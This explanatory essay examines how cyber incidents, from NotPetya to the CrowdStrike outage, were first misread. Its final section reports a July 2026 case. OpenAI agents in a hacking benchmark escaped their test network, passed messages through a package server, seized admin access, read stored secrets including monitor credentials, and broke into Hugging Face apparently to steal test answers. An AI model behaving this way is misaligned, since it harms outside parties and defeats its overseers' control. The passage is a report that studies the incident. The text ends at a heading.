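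Misidentifying the attack could also have left victims exposed after they restored their computers. A company that thought criminals had attacked it by email would have looked for a malicious attachment and considered the matter closed once its computers worked again. But the hidden code in M.E.Doc, present in some updates since April, had also been collecting email usernames and passwords. A company that reinstalled the program and kept its old passwords could have left the attackers a way back in. The number of companies that did so is unknown.

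These losses look small compared with the roughly $10 billion in total damage that Steinberg and colleagues cite from a White House assessment. Most of the destruction at the large companies happened before anyone had formed a view of the cause. A perfect diagnosis ten minutes into the attack would have prevented the ransom payments and some wasted effort, but it would have saved very few computers.

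### Maersk's shutdown and recovery

Maersk carried about one in five of the world's containers. Its staff took about two hours to disconnect its global network, according to Steinberg and colleagues. But Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year later, said most of the damage had happened within seven minutes (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*).

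The attack stopped work at 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. Cranes could not load or unload ships, trucks queued at the gates, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. The booking system, which brought in most of the shipping revenue, was also down. After some days, employees at the affected ports began working on paper and taking orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

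The recovery almost failed over a single type of server. Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which keep the map of the network and decide who may use what. Each could restore the others if they broke, an arrangement that works well unless all of them break together. NotPetya wiped every one that was online. After calling hundreds of offices, the recovery team found an intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office off the network before the attack reached it. The connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and a colleague flew it to Britain. (Powell's version puts the surviving server in Lagos and flies it to Copenhagen.)

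With that copy, Maersk could rebuild. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, which he would normally expect to take six months. Shepherd reports in *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* that shipping volume fell by only about 20% in the meantime. According to Maersk's *Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), chief executive Søren Skou told investors that volumes were back to normal after two weeks. Steinberg and colleagues write that full recovery took nearly two months.

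Maersk first estimated its loss from NotPetya at $200–300 million. Its *2017 Annual Report* gives a later estimate of $250–300 million, and an underlying profit from continuing businesses of $356 million for the year. Some of Maersk's staff reportedly thought even the later estimate was low, and it leaves out the losses of truckers and customers.

Very little of what Maersk did depended on knowing the cause. Disconnecting the network was right whether the attacker was a criminal group or a state. It would also have been right if a defective software update had been breaking the computers, because it would have kept the update from reaching more of them. Working on paper, talking over channels outside the damaged network, powering the refrigerated containers first and reinstalling from clean copies were also right whatever the cause. Disconnecting is expensive if the alarm is false, but thousands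 of screens had already gone dark by then, so a false alarm was no longer a serious possibility.

The most useful measures would have been those taken before the attack. Powell's main lesson was to keep backups offline, since the attackers had designed NotPetya to destroy any backup it could reach. Maersk's IT staff had also planned and budgeted for a redesign of the network's security. The company never carried it out, because the improvements did not count towards the IT executives' pay.

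Other victims were less lucky, and some mattered more to public safety than a shipping line. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost access to the computers used in cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week and to its administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Merck lost production of medicines, including vaccines.

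### An act of war, for insurance purposes

The question of who had sent NotPetya came up again in an insurance dispute. Merck had insured its property under "all risk" policies and claimed more than $1.4 billion for the attack, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023). The policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, so the insurers owed the money if NotPetya was a crime but might owe nothing if it was an act of war by Russia.

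Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023) reports that Merck notified 26 insurers, and that most of them reserved their rights under the war exclusion. The insurers' consultant reported that Russia had probably orchestrated the attack. Many insurers settled, but eight were still disputing the claim when the case reached the appeals court.

The insurers lost on 1 May 2023, when the New Jersey Appellate Division held in *Merck & Co. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023) that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a non-military company, whether a private actor or a government was behind it. The court held that "hostile or warlike action" required more than ill will or a wish to do harm. The insurers would therefore have to pay even if Russia was behind the attack. The remaining parties settled in January 2024, before the state's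 supreme court could hear a further appeal.

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, over a claim of more than $100 million. On 1 June 2018, less than four months after the British and American governments blamed Russia, Zurich refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. Mondelez sued in Illinois that October. They settled during the trial in 2022 on undisclosed terms, so this case produced no ruling.

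In both disputes, the victim stood to gain financially if the attack was not an act of war, and the insurer if it was. A company that announces during a crisis that a foreign state has attacked it may therefore give its insurer an argument for not paying. Merck's victory applied only to the old wording. Lloyd's of London has since required the insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, so attributing an attack to a state can determine whether the insurer pays. The insurers must also agree with customers on how to attribute such attacks.

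The published loss figures are rough. Steinberg and colleagues put Merck's loss at $870 million and FedEx's at $400 million. Together these exceed the "nearly $1 billion" that the indictment attributes to Merck, a FedEx subsidiary and Heritage Valley combined. Estimates of the number of companies affected also vary, from Powell's 600 to the 7,000 that Skou gave investors.

### Three other disguises

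NotPetya's authors imitated criminals. Other attackers have passed for a mechanical fault, a terrorist group and a rival state.

| Attack | First reading | Later judgement | Time to correction | Evidence that corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Criminal ransomware | Sabotage by Russian military intelligence | One day for the wiper; 233 days for London and Washington to name Russia | Random ID on the ransom screen; logs of the update server; undisclosed intelligence |
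| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Unreliable centrifuges | Sabotage, reportedly by the United States and Israel | Probably more than a year | Code that acted only on particular motor drives |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Attack by jihadists | Sabotage by Russian military intelligence | Two months in the press; ten years for France to name Russia | Servers shared with known Russian hackers |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, among other suspects | Sabotage by Russian military intelligence | Two to four weeks in the press; 32 months for criminal charges | A forged trace that did not match the program around it |

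Stuxnet is the closest of these to the water utility's problem, because its victims did not know there was an attacker. It interfered with the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, for example by changing their speed, while hiding the abnormal readings from the operators. The centrifuges were an old design that often broke anyway. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Iranian engineers had blamed bad parts and one another, as the attackers had hoped. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

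In June 2010 a small Belarusian antivirus company found the program while examining an Iranian customer's computers because they kept restarting, not because centrifuges had broken. Many analysts still thought it was meant to steal industrial secrets. The German engineer Ralph Langner argued in September that it was a weapon against one particular plant. In November the security company Symantec found that it looked for motor drives from two manufacturers running at the high frequencies that centrifuges need. Engineers at Natanz could have inspected rotors and bearings for years without learning this, because the evidence was in the controllers, whose readings they trusted.

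On the evening of 8 April 2015, attackers took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and used its social media accounts to post messages from a "CyberCaliphate" that professed loyalty to Islamic State. Few people in France found this hard to believe, three months after the murders at the magazine Charlie Hebdo. In June the security company FireEye reported that the group's website used the same block of internet addresses, and the same registration services, as hackers it had long linked to Russia. In 2018 the British government listed CyberCaliphate as an alias of the GRU, and in April 2025 France formally blamed the GRU for the attack.

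The jihadist label made little difference to the engineers. The broadcaster's director later told the BBC that a technician had saved the company by finding and unplugging the machine from which the damage was spreading. But the label was dangerous for a government deciding how to respond, because if France had retaliated in the first week, it would have attacked the wrong enemy.

The hackers behind Olympic Destroyer went to more trouble to disguise their work. Their program disrupted thousands of the organisers' computers on 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Analysts soon found code in it that resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, and other fragments that pointed to China. Two weeks later, US officials told the Washington Post that Russia had carried out the attack and tried to frame North Korea.

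Kaspersky published the technical proof of the forgery in March. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program they build, listing the tool versions used. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Lazarus program. But the rest of the file showed that it had been built with newer tools than the record listed, so the attackers must have copied the record in. The 2020 indictment charges two GRU officers with developing parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. The UK Foreign Office's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* puts the probability that their unit was responsible for Olympic Destroyer at 95% or more.

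The misleading evidence in these cases was mostly what the attackers chose to display, such as a ransom demand, a slogan or a normal reading on a screen. Investigators corrected the mistakes using things the attackers had needed to carry out the attacks, such as servers, stolen access or code written for one type of motor. A sensible investigator gives more weight to this second kind of evidence, but Olympic Destroyer shows that attackers can fake it too. That forgery was exposed because the malware contained a copied record of build tools that didn't match the newer ones actually used, a mismatch that a more careful forger would have avoided by using the older tools.

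### Why these cases give no error rate

These four famous cases can't show how often responders get the cause wrong, because people remember them for having been misread. When a company receives a ransom note and correctly assumes that criminals sent it, people rarely write a case study about it. The list would include NotPetya whether sabotage lay behind one ransom note in ten or one in ten thousand.

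The list also omits attacks that were never recognized as attacks. Stuxnet was discovered because some computers kept restarting. If they had worked normally, the broken centrifuges might still be blamed on poor engineering. Nobody knows how many other recorded engineering faults were deliberate.

The times to correction have the same problem, since an attack that nobody ever explains has no correction date. The later judgements also rest partly on intelligence that governments have not published. "Corrected" therefore means that investigators reached a better-supported explanation, and how certain that explanation is varies by case.

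Estimating how often responders' first explanations are wrong would require a different kind of record, one covering a large set of incidents, including false alarms, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. For each incident, it would need to include the explanation responders wrote down at the time and the final one.

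## Faults and minor intrusions first taken for major attacks

NotPetya's victims underestimated the attack. False alarms are the opposite mistake, and they are easier to forget because they often leave little damage to write about. Four cases are documented well enough to compare. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of breaking into military computers, but the intruders were teenagers. In 2011 an intelligence centre in Illinois blamed a Russian hacker for the failure of a worn-out water pump. People also wrongly suspected attacks when a defective security update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024 and when Spain and Portugal lost electricity in April 2025, although the harm in both cases was enormous.

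### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, analysts at the US Air Force's monitoring centre in San Antonio saw warnings of intrusions into about half a dozen networks. They were used to hundreds of suspicious entries a day, but these followed a pattern, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. The intruders came in through universities and used the same flaw in Solaris, an operating system common at military sites.

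The United States was then sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had shut UN weapons inspectors out of some sites. Investigators followed the intruders' trail to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told President Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war. The choice of targets added to the worry. In *Unclassified Testimony for George J. Tenet* (1998), the CIA director told senators that the intruders had reached no classified records but had entered the logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needs to deploy its forces.

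The evidence against Iraq was weaker than it looked. The intrusion was routed through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan as well as the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates stood out mainly because officials already suspected Iraq. Hackers who want to hide will use any machine they can get into, so an Iraqi intruder was only slightly more likely than a Californian one to use a server in the Gulf. By Bayes' rule, the use of that server should barely have raised officials' estimate of the probability that Iraq was responsible.

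In the FRONTLINE interview *John Hamre* (2003), Hamre later defended taking politics into account. He called the wider political situation an important indication of whether a country is under attack, since a state on the edge of war would want to disrupt its enemy's deployment. This is reasonable, because an Iraqi attack was more probable that February than in a quiet month. But the crisis did not reduce the number of teenagers who might break in, and officials who let the tension raise their suspicion of Iraq, then treated a Gulf server as further proof because of the same tension, were counting the tension twice.

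Hamre's first guess didn't last long. Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, quotes him as saying that after about a week officials were convinced that the intruders were probably hackers, but that the overseas connection kept them from being sure. Identifying them took roughly two more weeks. Investigators needed a court order to trace the connection beyond the nearest internet provider, and they sought nine orders. In the meantime they quietly kept the intruders out of new sites and steered them towards already compromised ones with little worth taking, which was sensible whatever the intruders' nationality.

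The trail ended at a house in Cloverdale, California. Two 16-year-olds had carried out the intrusions with guidance from an older teenager in Israel.

Officials had overestimated the intruders, who had minor aims and little skill, but at first undercounted the victims. An FBI memo of 25 February listed at least 11 compromised Defense Department systems. Vatis (1999), head of the FBI's infrastructure protection centre, told the Senate in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment, October 1999* that the total was more than 500 government and private systems, at least 200 of them unclassified military ones.

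The Pentagon responded to the false alarm with 24-hour shifts, a crisis action team and a great deal of monitoring and cleanup, some of which the real intrusions would have required anyway. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq over the intrusions, but it was preparing airstrikes over the inspections. Only a UN agreement with Baghdad on 23 February averted them, at about the time investigators were closing in on Cloverdale. If the talks had failed, the United States might have gone to war while some of its officials still wondered whether Iraq had already attacked.

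### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 a pump failed at Curran-Gardner, a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman found in the control system's logs that somebody at a Russian internet address had logged in with a contractor's credentials. The district told a state agency, and the news reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, a "fusion center" where state and federal agencies pool reports of threats. In a note issued on 10 November, titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", the centre alleged that an intruder from Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out.

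Stuxnet had become public the year before, and people who worked on industrial control systems were expecting a similar attack in the United States. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack on Illinois water utility may confirm Stuxnet warnings* quoted experts who thought the Illinois incident might be the first known successful attempt to destroy a piece of critical US infrastructure.

The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, had been on holiday in Russia with his family that June. Somebody from the water district called his mobile phone and asked him to check some data, so he logged in and gave his advice without mentioning where he was. He told the Associated Press (2011) that one phone call from the investigators would have cleared the matter up.

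Every item in the log was accurate. The address was Russian, the credentials belonged to the contractor, Mimlitz, and the pump had broken. The analysts' mistake was to connect a login in June with a breakdown in November, even though pumps often break without being attacked. Better log analysis alone would not have told them why Mimlitz's account was used from Russia, because he knew the reason but the log did not record it.

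The federal government's specialists in industrial control systems, ICS-CERT, heard of the note on 16 November. They found nothing to support it in the log file they received, and at the district's request they sent a team to interview staff and inspect the equipment. The *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, said that ICS-CERT and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion or stolen credentials, and no malicious traffic from Russia. The correction came 13 days after the fusion center's note, but six of those days had passed before ICS-CERT heard of the note.

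Investigators still didn't know why the pump had failed. ICS-CERT (2011) reported in its December newsletter that an independent inspector later found physical and mechanical problems that had developed over time. In this case investigators could reject the attack theory before they had explained the fault, because the theory depended on one suspicious login and they could account for it.

The pump failure affected no customers, but the false alarm led to a federal investigation, a minor national panic and several difficult days for a contractor whose company came under suspicion. The Washington Times (2011) reported that an association of large water utilities told its members to monitor their systems and review their protections. These steps took little effort and were probably worth taking anyway. The episode also helped provoke a real intrusion. A hacker calling himself "Pr0f", irritated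 by official reassurances, posted screenshots from the controls of a water plant in South Houston, Texas.

The fusion center lost some credibility too. Schneier's *Hack Against SCADA System* quotes Joe Weiss, the control-system expert who made the note public, as shocked that the center had issued it without checking any of it first. Weiss had a point, although he had spread the note himself. According to the Associated Press, the center meant its reports as raw initial information, not conclusions. Analysts need to be able to share such information early, but the note's title did not include "possible" or "suspected", and once the note reached reporters, few readers could have known how tentative it was.

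### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a routine configuration file, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). By then the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into repeated restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

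A text message woke Jeffrey Ferranti, chief digital officer of Duke University Health System, to tell him that his hospitals' computers were down. He first suspected ransomware, as did executives at other health systems, according to Becker's *The questions health system CIOs have after the global IT outage*. Tens of thousands of Duke's workstations showed blank blue screens. Duke activated its hospital incident command without knowing the cause, and later that day it had more than 100 IT staff trained to repair the machines.

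Ransomware was a reasonable guess. Criminals had attacked several large American health companies that year, and a fault that strikes thousands of computers at once looks coordinated, though an automatic update can produce the same pattern. B.J. Moore, chief information officer of the hospital group Providence, told the Advisory Board (2024) that during a cyberattack, alerts go off and staff can start closing parts of the network, whereas none of Providence's warning systems caught this fault. The absence of alerts was weak evidence that the cause was not an attack.

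The same day, the American Hospital Association (2024) relayed CrowdStrike's statement that this was "not a security incident or cyberattack" but a defect in a single update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on 6 August, explained the defect more fully. Falcon's code supplied 20 values for a certain check, but the check's definition listed 21. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so the program never looked for it. The new file required a specific value there, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows. The mismatch had existed since February, but the tests missed it because they also accepted any value in that field.

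Outsiders could check parts of CrowdStrike's account themselves. Its driver appeared in the crash records on customers' own computers, and the machines worked again once somebody removed the update file. Independent confirmation mattered because a supplier whose update system had been hijacked might also prefer to call the result a bug. NotPetya had arrived in this way, through an update from a trusted supplier.

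Recovery was slow even after the cause was known. Many computers could not stay running long enough to download the corrected file, so staff had to repair them one at a time. The number of Windows machines online with Falcon took until 29 July to return to about 99% of its level before the update. In the meantime, hospitals postponed operations and appointments. A later study found disruption at more than 750 US hospitals, with nearly one in five of the outages affecting systems used directly in patient care, according to Becker's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. The few hours in which people suspected ransomware added very little to the disruption caused by the fault itself.

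### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that 15 gigawatts of generation, about 60% of what Spain was using, had disappeared in five seconds. Many people found it hard to believe that a modern grid could fail like this by itself, and Europeans had heard warnings about Russian sabotage for three years. That afternoon, the head of Andalusia's regional government publicly suggested that a cyberattack had caused the blackout.

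National officials were more careful. The next day Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, announced that it had found no intrusion into its control systems. Sánchez still refused to rule out any explanation, and a judge at the National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage. Both responses were consistent with Red Eléctrica's finding, which covered only its own systems. Power stations, solar farms and local distribution networks had their own control systems, and an attacker might have used any of them.

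A government committee investigated for seven weeks. One group of specialists searched the companies' digital systems for signs of an attack, and another reconstructed the electrical failure. In June the committee reported that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack and that the grid had collapsed because of excessive voltage. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Many of the generators had also been helping to hold the voltage down, so as they disconnected, the voltage rose further and caused others to disconnect. This kind of collapse can happen within seconds without anyone directing it. In October 2025 an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, described the same chain of events in its factual report.

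The Spanish inquiry needed both its search for an intruder and its electrical analysis. The simulated oilfield attacks showed that a search can miss a skilled intruder, so finding none is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. The electrical explanation was not enough by itself either, because somebody could have caused the first disconnections on purpose. With both, investigators could explain the blackout without an attacker and had found no trace of one.

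Investigators ruled out sabotage, but the inquiry did not end the argument over who was responsible for the accident. The committee criticised both Red Eléctrica's planning and power stations that had failed to control the voltage as required. Red Eléctrica and the generating companies blamed each other. Grid engineers had reconnected almost all of Spain's customers by the following morning, without needing to know whether the cause was sabotage or who was at fault.

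This was at most a partial false alarm. Officials investigated possible sabotage, but none of them treated it as established or retaliated against anyone.

### Why some mistakes lasted longer

| Case | Did whoever caused it come forward? | Who held the decisive record? | Did politics supply a suspect? | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | No; the teenagers were hiding | Internet providers and universities, partly behind court orders | Yes, Iraq | About three weeks; one week for a good guess |
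| Illinois water pump | No; nobody asked the contractor | The contractor | Partly; a Russian address soon after Stuxnet | 13 days |
| CrowdStrike | Yes, the same day | CrowdStrike, with confirmation on customers' machines | No particular state | Hours |
| Iberian blackout | No; the companies blamed one another | Many companies, each with a part | Only a general suspicion of Russia | One day for the grid operator's own systems; seven weeks for the official finding |

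CrowdStrike's quick admission made the greatest difference. The company knew what it had released at 04:09 and when the crashes began, and it told everyone else within hours. It had little chance of hiding its mistake, because millions of machines held the evidence. Admitting the mistake still risked expensive lawsuits, and Delta Air Lines later sued. A supplier whose mistake had affected one customer, and who held the only record of it, would have had more reason to wait for its lawyers.

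Mimlitz was just as willing to explain himself. Investigators in Illinois lost time because they assumed his credentials had been stolen and did not ask him about them. Calling the account's owner takes five minutes and is worth doing early in almost any incident involving valid credentials, as long as the caller remembers that the owner might be the culprit.

The number of organisations holding the evidence seems to matter as much as their honesty. Red Eléctrica could not have cleared the generating companies in the Spanish blackout, even by disclosing everything it knew. The Solar Sunrise investigators had to piece together records held by providers in several countries. An AI incident could resemble either the CrowdStrike outage or the Spanish blackout. A developer that keeps the full transcript of an agent's work can establish much of what happened within an afternoon, if it checks and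 is willing to share what it finds. But if agents from several companies have been acting on one another's output, each company may truthfully report that its own part looks normal.

Political tension seems to have affected how frightening the wrong explanation was more than how long it lasted. Iraq was the most specific suspect in the four cases, yet the Pentagon had largely stopped suspecting it after a week. The Iberian inquiry took longer, with hardly any suspect. Four cases are too few to separate these influences, particularly as the technical problems were so different. They do suggest that a responder should ask who has the missing record before considering motives.

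### What the false alarms cost

Escalation is the most serious harm a false alarm can cause, and it did not happen in any of these four cases. Solar Sunrise came closest, because American forces were already preparing to strike the country under suspicion. The Illinois fusion center accused somebody in Russia of destroying American infrastructure, but federal officials said from the start that they saw no evidence of a threat to public safety, and nothing came of the accusation.

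The responses to these false alarms wasted some work, but some of it was useful anyway. Many administrators had ignored a December 1997 warning about the Solaris flaw, and the search for Iraqi hackers finally gave them a reason to fix it. Duke's incident command was as useful for a bad update as it would have been for ransomware. The inquiry into the Illinois pump was the most wasteful, because a mechanic's inspection and a phone call might have been enough.

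None of the four cases shows a false alarm making people slower to react to the next warning, though this is plausible, and Weiss's complaint about the fusion center suggests how it might start. After Solar Sunrise, the American government did more to guard against attacks. In May 1998 Clinton signed a directive that formally established the FBI's new infrastructure protection centre, which had begun work during the intrusions. Hamre told FRONTLINE that he regretted nothing he had said in 1999 about being at war in cyberspace, although the attacks had "looked more serious than they turned out to have been", because it had pushed the Pentagon to improve its security.

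He was judging his own conduct, so his account deserves some skepticism. He also conceded that talk of cyber warfare had put off American businesses, which saw war as the government's job and paid less attention to securing their own networks. If he was right, exaggerated alarm harmed the companies that owned most of the infrastructure he was trying to protect, even without a single wrong retaliation.

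Later in 1998, after Solar Sunrise, investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, which was the work of a foreign state. It would have been a worse mistake to conclude from Solar Sunrise that teenagers are behind every alarming intrusion.

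## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: what each side believed and did

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, then spent days investigating parts of the same incident without realising it. Hugging Face was repairing the damage and didn't know whose agents had caused it. OpenAI, which was running the agents, thought it had a problem inside its own test network.

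Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of roughly 900 tests of whether an AI can turn a known software bug into a working attack. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had confined them to a network where they could fetch software packages from an internal server but had no direct access to the internet. The agents escaped that network and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to steal the answers to the tests.

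Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's side comes from the company's technical report of 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew and decided, although its account is unflattering enough to be fairly believable. The best record of what the victim believed is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, before anybody knew the cause of the intrusion.

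Some of the beliefs in this table are inferences from what each company did.

| Date | Company | What it knew | What it believed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Agents in a hacking test were scanning its research network and using the package server as a message board | This was a side effect of the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI | The package server had failed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | One server had a security flaw | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, began fixing the flaw |
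| 7 July | OpenAI | The known flaw was closed | The tests were safe to run again | Resumed them |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder was in its production systems | Somebody was attacking it with AI agents | Removed the intruder, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The intruder was an autonomous agent system | A malicious operator was behind it | Published a notice that named no model or owner; had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement |
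| 17 July | OpenAI | What Hugging Face had published | Its own data might be affected | Asked Hugging Face about this as a customer |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A new alert concerned the package server, and the activity came from ExploitGym | This was a separate, internal incident | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both | The agents had held credentials that Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken | The two incidents were probably one | Compared evidence; OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether |
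| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible | The same | Told the public |

### OpenAI's earlier warnings

A security monitoring tool raised the 27 June alert after it detected something on the research network checking other machines for open ports, a common first step in a break-in. Responders traced this to agents in an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were leaving one another messages on the package server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

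OpenAI's account of that day doesn't give the responders' reasons, but some are easy to guess. The test asked the agents to hack things, so signs of hacking were expected, and everything the responders could see was happening on OpenAI's own machines. A port scan is likely whether agents are doing the test or escaping from it, so seeing one does little to distinguish the two. The messages were better evidence because nobody had designed the test to include them.

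The responders had the technical facts largely right but misjudged their significance. They also seem to have given little weight to the fact that pausing an internal test only wastes some computing time and delays a result. If that does a hundredth as much harm as a break-in at another company, pausing is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing such a break-in.

OpenAI did pause its tests the following week, but the pause was not enough by itself. The agents' heavy use of the package server knocked it out late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. OpenAI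 reported the flaw to the server's maker the same day and resumed the tests on 7 July.

This was a good response to a defective server, but it left the agents with the same tasks and the same reasons to look for another way out. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart, agents reached the public internet again.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when the server was rebuilt, or did not see why it mattered. But the responders of 27 June had seen the board, and an internal team had noticed it in late May, along with agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI seems to have done some of both, since some staff noticed the signs and others, who could have acted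 on them, never heard about them.

OpenAI partly blames its incident categories, writing that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual definitions of a safety incident or a security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. A security team that finds no outside intruder may think the matter belongs to the researchers, while researchers who see an agent cheating on a test may not think to call security. OpenAI is now writing rules under which certain behaviour, such as an attempt to get round a boundary, is enough to trigger escalation. Under such a rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would not have had to classify the incident before escalating it.

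### Hugging Face's unknown attacker

The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By Monday, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real signals from noise, flagged the compromise. Staff closed the way in, removed the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

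Hugging Face got much right in its notice of 16 July. It wrote that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and appeared to be built on a framework for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Both suggestions were wrong. A commercial developer had removed the safeguards from its own models to test them.

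Hugging Face had left the right explanation off its list of possible causes. Any method that starts from such a list has this weakness, because Bayes' rule can only move probability among the explanations on the list.

It would be unfair to blame Hugging Face for this. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking anyone without authorisation, so Hugging Face had no precedent to consider. The intruder also behaved like a capable human attacker, stealing credentials and moving from one system to the next. The one odd sign was its interest in cybersecurity datasets. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had been browsing these datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. But a spy might want them too, and the source code and credentials that the agents took would have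 been useful to almost any attacker.

The assumption of a malicious operator may have affected how Hugging Face read its evidence. The company said in its notice that its analysis had helped separate real damage from "decoy activity", a phrase that implies somebody was trying to mislead the defenders. By late July, it was describing most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions as failures (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Some of what it had taken for decoys may have been failed actions.

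### The matching credentials

The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but this didn't help identify the intruder. OpenAI had read the notice and asked, as any customer might, whether the intrusion had affected its data, but not whether its own agents could be the intruder.

Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its servers. Now Hugging Face, a supplier, was describing hacking agents of unknown origin. The link looks obvious with hindsight, but to see it, somebody at OpenAI would have needed to know about both events and to doubt that the repair of 5 and 6 July had worked. Hugging Face's description also fitted many other culprits. In the Illinois pump case, investigators failed to make a phone call that would have cleared up the mystery. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact, but they did not discuss the possible link.

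At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. It had not detected the break-in at Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool.

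During the investigation, responders found an account that the agents had taken over on another company's service and used to store files. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems.

That match made a connection possible but did not prove it, because two separate intruders could have obtained the same credentials. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same hijacked storage account. This was stronger evidence, because all of these matches together are much harder to explain as a coincidence.

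It is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised the server's name before then. If they had, they might reasonably have assumed OpenAI was another victim whose machine the intruder was using, like the Gulf internet provider in Solar Sunrise.

The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Right after describing how the models had got into Hugging Face's servers, it said that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but readers could easily think that OpenAI had also detected the intrusion at Hugging Face, which it had not. The fuller account followed in August.

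### Where the accounts differ on dates

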